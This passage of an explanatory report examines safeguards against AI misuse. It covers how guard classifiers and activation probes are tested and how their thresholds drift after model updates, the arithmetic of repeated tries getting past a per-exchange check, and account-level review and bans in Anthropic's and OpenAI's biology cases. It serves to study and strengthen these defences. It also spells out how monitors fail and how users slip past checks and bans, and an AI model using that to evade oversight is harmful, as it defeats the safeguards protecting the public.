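The share rose to 99% when the researchers gave WildGuard the plainly worded request behind each disguise. It then blocked 98 of 100, and the attack success rate fell to 1%, from between 25% and 48%. A real guard would never see the plain request, but the researchers found that publicly released testing code makes it easy to test a guard this way by mistake. The code stores only one version of each prompt, so it cannot distinguish the request an attacker sent from the one the benchmark recorded. An operator who set a threshold from such a test would expect a recall of 98% but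 get about 30%.

In a third setting, WildGuard never received the harmful content, so it blocked nothing and every refusal came from the model. Such a failure can be hard to detect from the overall refusal rate. In one comparison, one system refused all 100 harmful requests and another refused 91, but the first system's guard had blocked 99 of them and the second's had blocked none.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the guard's share of refusals does not measure how much protection it adds. The guard runs first, so its share includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. In one set of 100 requests, WildGuard blocked 28 and the model refused 34 of the other 72, or 47%. If the model would also have refused 47% of the 28, the guard added only about 15 refusals. To measure the added protection, an operator has to run the same requests with and without the guard.

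A guard with high recall can also block many harmless requests. In another test, WildGuard blocked all 100 plainly worded harmful requests. It also blocked 13% of ordinary harmless requests and 78% of harmless requests chosen because they look suspicious, as calculated from the differences that Zhang and colleagues report. Another open guard, Llama Guard 3, blocked 81 of the harmful requests, but only about 1% of the ordinary harmless ones and 10% of the suspicious-looking ones. A company that judged the two guards only by how many harmful requests they blocked would choose WildGuard, although Llama Guard 3 would probably serve most of its customers better.

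### After the model changes

An activation probe depends on the guarded model's internal states, so its scores can change when the company updates that model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this change across 16 public updates of open models. For each update, they trained a probe on the old version, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then used both unchanged on the new version. They repeated the test for two of the updates with a second set of prompts, which gave 18 comparisons.

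The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. For the other nine, the researchers chose the updates using a rule they had set before seeing any results. The rate at least doubled in two of those and fell by at least half in one. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so it is unclear why the first group did so much worse.

The largest increase in the share of harmless exchanges flagged by the probe was from 1.01% to 15.12%. If the probe were the first stage of a cascade handling a million harmless exchanges, it would escalate about 151,000 of them instead of 10,000. The stronger check would have 15 times as many exchanges to review, and if its error rate stayed the same, it would wrongly block 15 times as many harmless users.

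AUROC, the usual test of a probe, would not have revealed the problem, because it changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if an update adds the same amount to every score, AUROC stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

A small shift is enough. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, a 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold at μ + 2.33s. If an update raises the mean by d standard deviations and multiplies the spread by k, the new rate is

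1 − Φ((2.33 − d)/k),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With the spread unchanged, a rise of 0.27 standard deviations doubles the rate to 2%, and a rise of 1.3 increases it to about 15%. A 50% wider spread with the same mean gives about 6%. Real scores need not be normal, but Shire and Kim found that the new mean and standard deviation predicted the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 cases. The figure was 77% for the cases where the rate had moved substantially.

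Operators can use this to get a warning with little effort, by keeping a set of harmless prompts, scoring them on the new model, and estimating the false-positive rate from the mean and spread of their scores. In the first group of updates, with probes at many layers, this method detected about 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC detected only 2%. A general statistical test for any change in the scores detected more of the real problems, but it raised an alarm in almost half the cases where nothing important had changed.

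Repairing the threshold is also simple. When Shire and Kim reset it using the stored harmless prompts, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target in the first group of updates. A more elaborate repair mapped the new model's internal states onto the old one's. It preserved the ranking of prompts but often left the false-positive rate far from its target. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the same recall, so an operator also needs a set of harmful prompts to check it.

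The stored prompts have to resemble current traffic. In a similar study, Shire and Kim found that resetting the threshold worked only when the prompts came from the same population as the original ones. They also found that additional safety training changed the false-positive rate more than the same amount of general training, so updates meant to make the model safer may most need a new threshold.

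Companies that train a new probe for every model version avoid some of this problem, although they still have to set the new probe's threshold. Anthropic, for example, trained separate probes for Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Changes in the model's internal states don't affect a classifier that examines only text, but a new model may write different replies, which could change the scores of a classifier that checks replies.

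The number of stored prompts determines how small a change an operator can detect. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a true rate of 1%, the probe would flag about 10, and the count would usually fall between 4 and 17. A doubling to 2% would be fairly clear, but a rise to 1.3% would not. With a threshold set for 0.1%, like those Anthropic used on WildChat, the operator would need about 10,000 prompts for the same precision. To find out whether an update has made the check stricter for biologists, the operator would need a separate set of biologists' requests of that size.

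## Review of a user's activity across conversations

The guard checks in the earlier cases judge one exchange, or at most one conversation as it unfolds. Someone who spreads a project over weeks of separate conversations may never send a request that looks dangerous by itself. AI companies therefore also review an account's activity over time. Reviewers can then use evidence that a single exchange rarely contains, such as how a user's requests fit together and which institution the user works for.

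*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) gives a clear example from outside biology. An app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented characters on its dating apps, and within two weeks they had talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human, but its instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot. Anthropic says neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible in any exchange. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy goods, apparently for Russian defence customers, and each request about a price or a supplier looked mundane.

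### Ten tries at the same check

If a person makes ten dangerous requests and a check has an independent 85.5% chance of blocking each one, the chance that it blocks all ten is 0.855¹⁰, or about 21%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 79%.

At a block rate of 85.5%, a person who allows ten tries for an answer has a 79% chance of getting it. If a project needs ten answers, the chance of getting all ten is 0.79¹⁰, or about 10%. With 20 tries for each answer, it rises to about 64%. But the person is blocked about six times for every answer, so someone who collects all ten will have set off the check about 59 times. A check that evaluates each exchange separately does not take those earlier blocks into account.

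In practice, a person's tries are not independent, because some people have much better methods than others. Suppose the check blocks only 57% of tries by a quarter of people and 95% of tries by everyone else. The average block rate is still 85.5%, but the share of people who get at least one answer in ten tries falls to about 55%. Nearly everyone in the quarter with better methods gets an answer, and that group averages more than four answers each. Leakage is then concentrated in fewer accounts, so banning one of them prevents more of it. People also learn from each block, which makes their later tries more likely to work, and a ban at least interrupts that learning.

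Counting blocks would be a simple way to find these accounts. If a company reviewed everyone with five or more blocks in ten requests, it would find 99.9% of people whose requests the check blocks 85.5% of the time. An ordinary user whose requests the check wrongly blocks 1% of the time would have about a one in 40 million chance of reaching five. However, Anthropic's 2025 classifiers wrongly blocked 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions. At that rate, about 9% of chemists who asked ten such questions would reach five blocks, so a high count is reason to review an account but not enough to ban it. Counting blocks also misses anyone whose requests never set off a check.

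### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes five biology cases, all involving working scientists, and withholds their names, institutions and countries.

| Research | What the checks on single exchanges did | What Anthropic learned from the wider activity |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application on a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests | The work was planned for a military institute, and dozens of other researchers used the same platform |
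| Bird flu | Kept the work off stronger models, but not off weaker ones | Thousands of messages over several weeks belonged to one research plan |
| Grant application on pox viruses | Let the work through | The account served more than a dozen unrelated customers |
| Animal venoms | Let most of the work through | The research was part of a state-supported programme |
| Redesigned toxins | Let most of the work through | The research was part of a national programme |

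Anthropic explains what started its investigation in only one of these cases. In May 2026, its biology classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application on the mosquito-borne virus. The application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute. The classifier appeared to have blocked every related exchange, so the case would have counted as a success on the classifier's record alone, but Anthropic investigated further and found the platform.

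The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which have lighter biology safeguards than Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design. That estimate fits what the company knows about those models' abilities, but no outside group has published a review of the conversations.

The checks let the venom and toxin projects through by design. Anthropic built its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these scientists were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that, in highly technical dual-use fields, a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because the text does not reliably show what the user intends.

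The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes all of them as potentially concerning, but Anthropic says most were ordinary civilian science and some had notable dual-use potential, without giving a number for either group. Because the search turned up mainly harmless research, it suggests that an institution's name is a weak signal by itself.

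### Bans without proof of intent

Anthropic writes of the five cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm". *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, by Volz in the New York Times, reports that the company chose caution because missing a malicious project could have severe consequences. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the newspaper that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the virus research into a weapon, but that such work at a military institution is concerning.

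More investigation might not have settled the question, because scientists may not know what their own work is for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A reviewer who read every message from one of these researchers could have found them honestly describing a harmless purpose.

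Anthropic says that people in these cases had got round its limits on where Claude is available, and it gives this as the reason for the bans in the venom and toxin cases. A company can establish that someone broke a regional rule without judging their motives. This makes the bans easier to defend, but it also means the cases are little guide to what Anthropic would do if a scientist in a permitted country did the same research openly.

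Some reactions went further than Anthropic's evidence. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, told the Times that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". The published cases support "state-sponsored" for some of the research, but not "weapons developers". CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* understates the evidence. It quotes Anthropic as saying that the cases "cannot concretely demonstrate" that anyone would use the models' abilities to develop such weapons, but Anthropic wrote this about tests of its models. Anthropic presents the cases as the real-world evidence that tests cannot supply. The cases are good evidence that scientists at institutions of concern want to use Claude for dual-use work, but much weaker evidence that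 any of them wanted a weapon.

### OpenAI's account enforcement

OpenAI described a similar review when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Automated systems scan conversations, and the company uses its taxonomy of biological threats to pick out accounts for human review. Reviewers, including experts on biological threats, look for people trying to create such a threat. OpenAI bans these users, tries to stop them from returning under other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* adds that the company may investigate a user further before deciding.

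OpenAI claims that if its model gives dangerous help and the real-time monitors miss it, reviewing the user's activity across conversations will catch the user before severe harm follows, because it expects that someone would need weeks or months of use to succeed. According to *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI looked for patterns of prolonged malicious use instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question. In practice OpenAI does both, since it also has the real-time monitors.

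OpenAI's published test of the enforcement process used only two days of traffic from its red-teamers. Every red-teamer active on those days entered the queue for high-risk review, and staff banned all of their accounts. These people were openly trying to extract as much dangerous material as they could, so the test shows that the process works on conspicuous accounts. It provides little evidence about whether the process would catch a patient user who asks plausible questions. OpenAI does not report how many harmless accounts reached the queue.

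A ban can also affect people other than the one who caused it. OpenAI says in its cybersecurity guidance for developers that it may limit access for one end user or a whole organisation once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the organisation gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, one person's activity could cause everyone in the organisation to lose access.

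The two companies seem to have made different decisions about telling the authorities. Anthropic shared its findings about the platform for virus researchers with governments and other AI companies, although it did not accuse the scientists of planning harm. OpenAI did not notify US law enforcement in the cases that the Wall Street Journal reported. The cases differ, and Anthropic had evidence of a military connection. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* notes that US law does not generally require companies to report such requests, so they have a lot of discretion.

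### What account review costs

The most obvious weakness is that the user may already have what they wanted. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* describes suspended ChatGPT users who had received step-by-step guides. A reviewer may have little time to act. In the pox virus case, Claude Opus 5 helped draft the complete grant application in about an hour. Laboratory work takes much longer, so a review that comes too late to prevent leakage could still prevent harm.

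Bans may not last, either. The operator of the platform for virus researchers regained access within days of being banned. Anthropic later saw signs that the virus research had continued and that Claude was helping to edit the written results. Anthropic also banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on other models and kept working.

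Review across conversations also requires a company to store those conversations and let staff read some of them. Anthropic argues that finding misuse in biology requires retaining data. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company keeps none of their content, so a later reviewer has little to examine. In cybersecurity, OpenAI blocks additional messages from such customers, which partly makes up for this.

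Losing privacy can be serious for scientists even if they aren't banned, because their conversations with an AI model may contain unpublished ideas, grant applications and confidential results. Anthropic's staff read such material in the five cases, and the company says researchers can inadvertently disclose secrets with defensive value to governments. That may well be true, but a harmless researcher could reasonably object to a private company collecting this information and passing it on. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names because identifying them could put them in danger.

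No published figure shows how many scientists Anthropic has banned by mistake. The closest data cover bans for every reason, including fraud and spam. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals.

Those figures give only a wide range for the rate of wrongful bans. The rate would be about 0.4% if the 42,000 were the only mistakes, and about 10.6%, or 1.2 million accounts, if the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned. The true rate is probably well below the second figure, because people who run fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal. Anthropic (2026) reports only 1.45 million bans in the previous six months, and the steep rise more likely comes from mass-produced accounts than from closer scrutiny of biologists.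 Even if the overall rate is low, the rate among scientists could still be high, and the same is true of refusals.

Reviewers can reduce these mistakes, but few people know enough about both biology and weapons to judge an ambiguous project. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten of a million accounts belong to people with a harmful project. An automated scan flags nine of them and 0.1% of the rest, sending about 1,009 accounts to the experts. At an hour per account, one expert would need about 25 working weeks, and an account with thousands of messages would take far longer than an hour. If the experts correctly clear 99% of the harmless accounts, the company will still ban about ten innocent users, along with at most nine people who meant harm.
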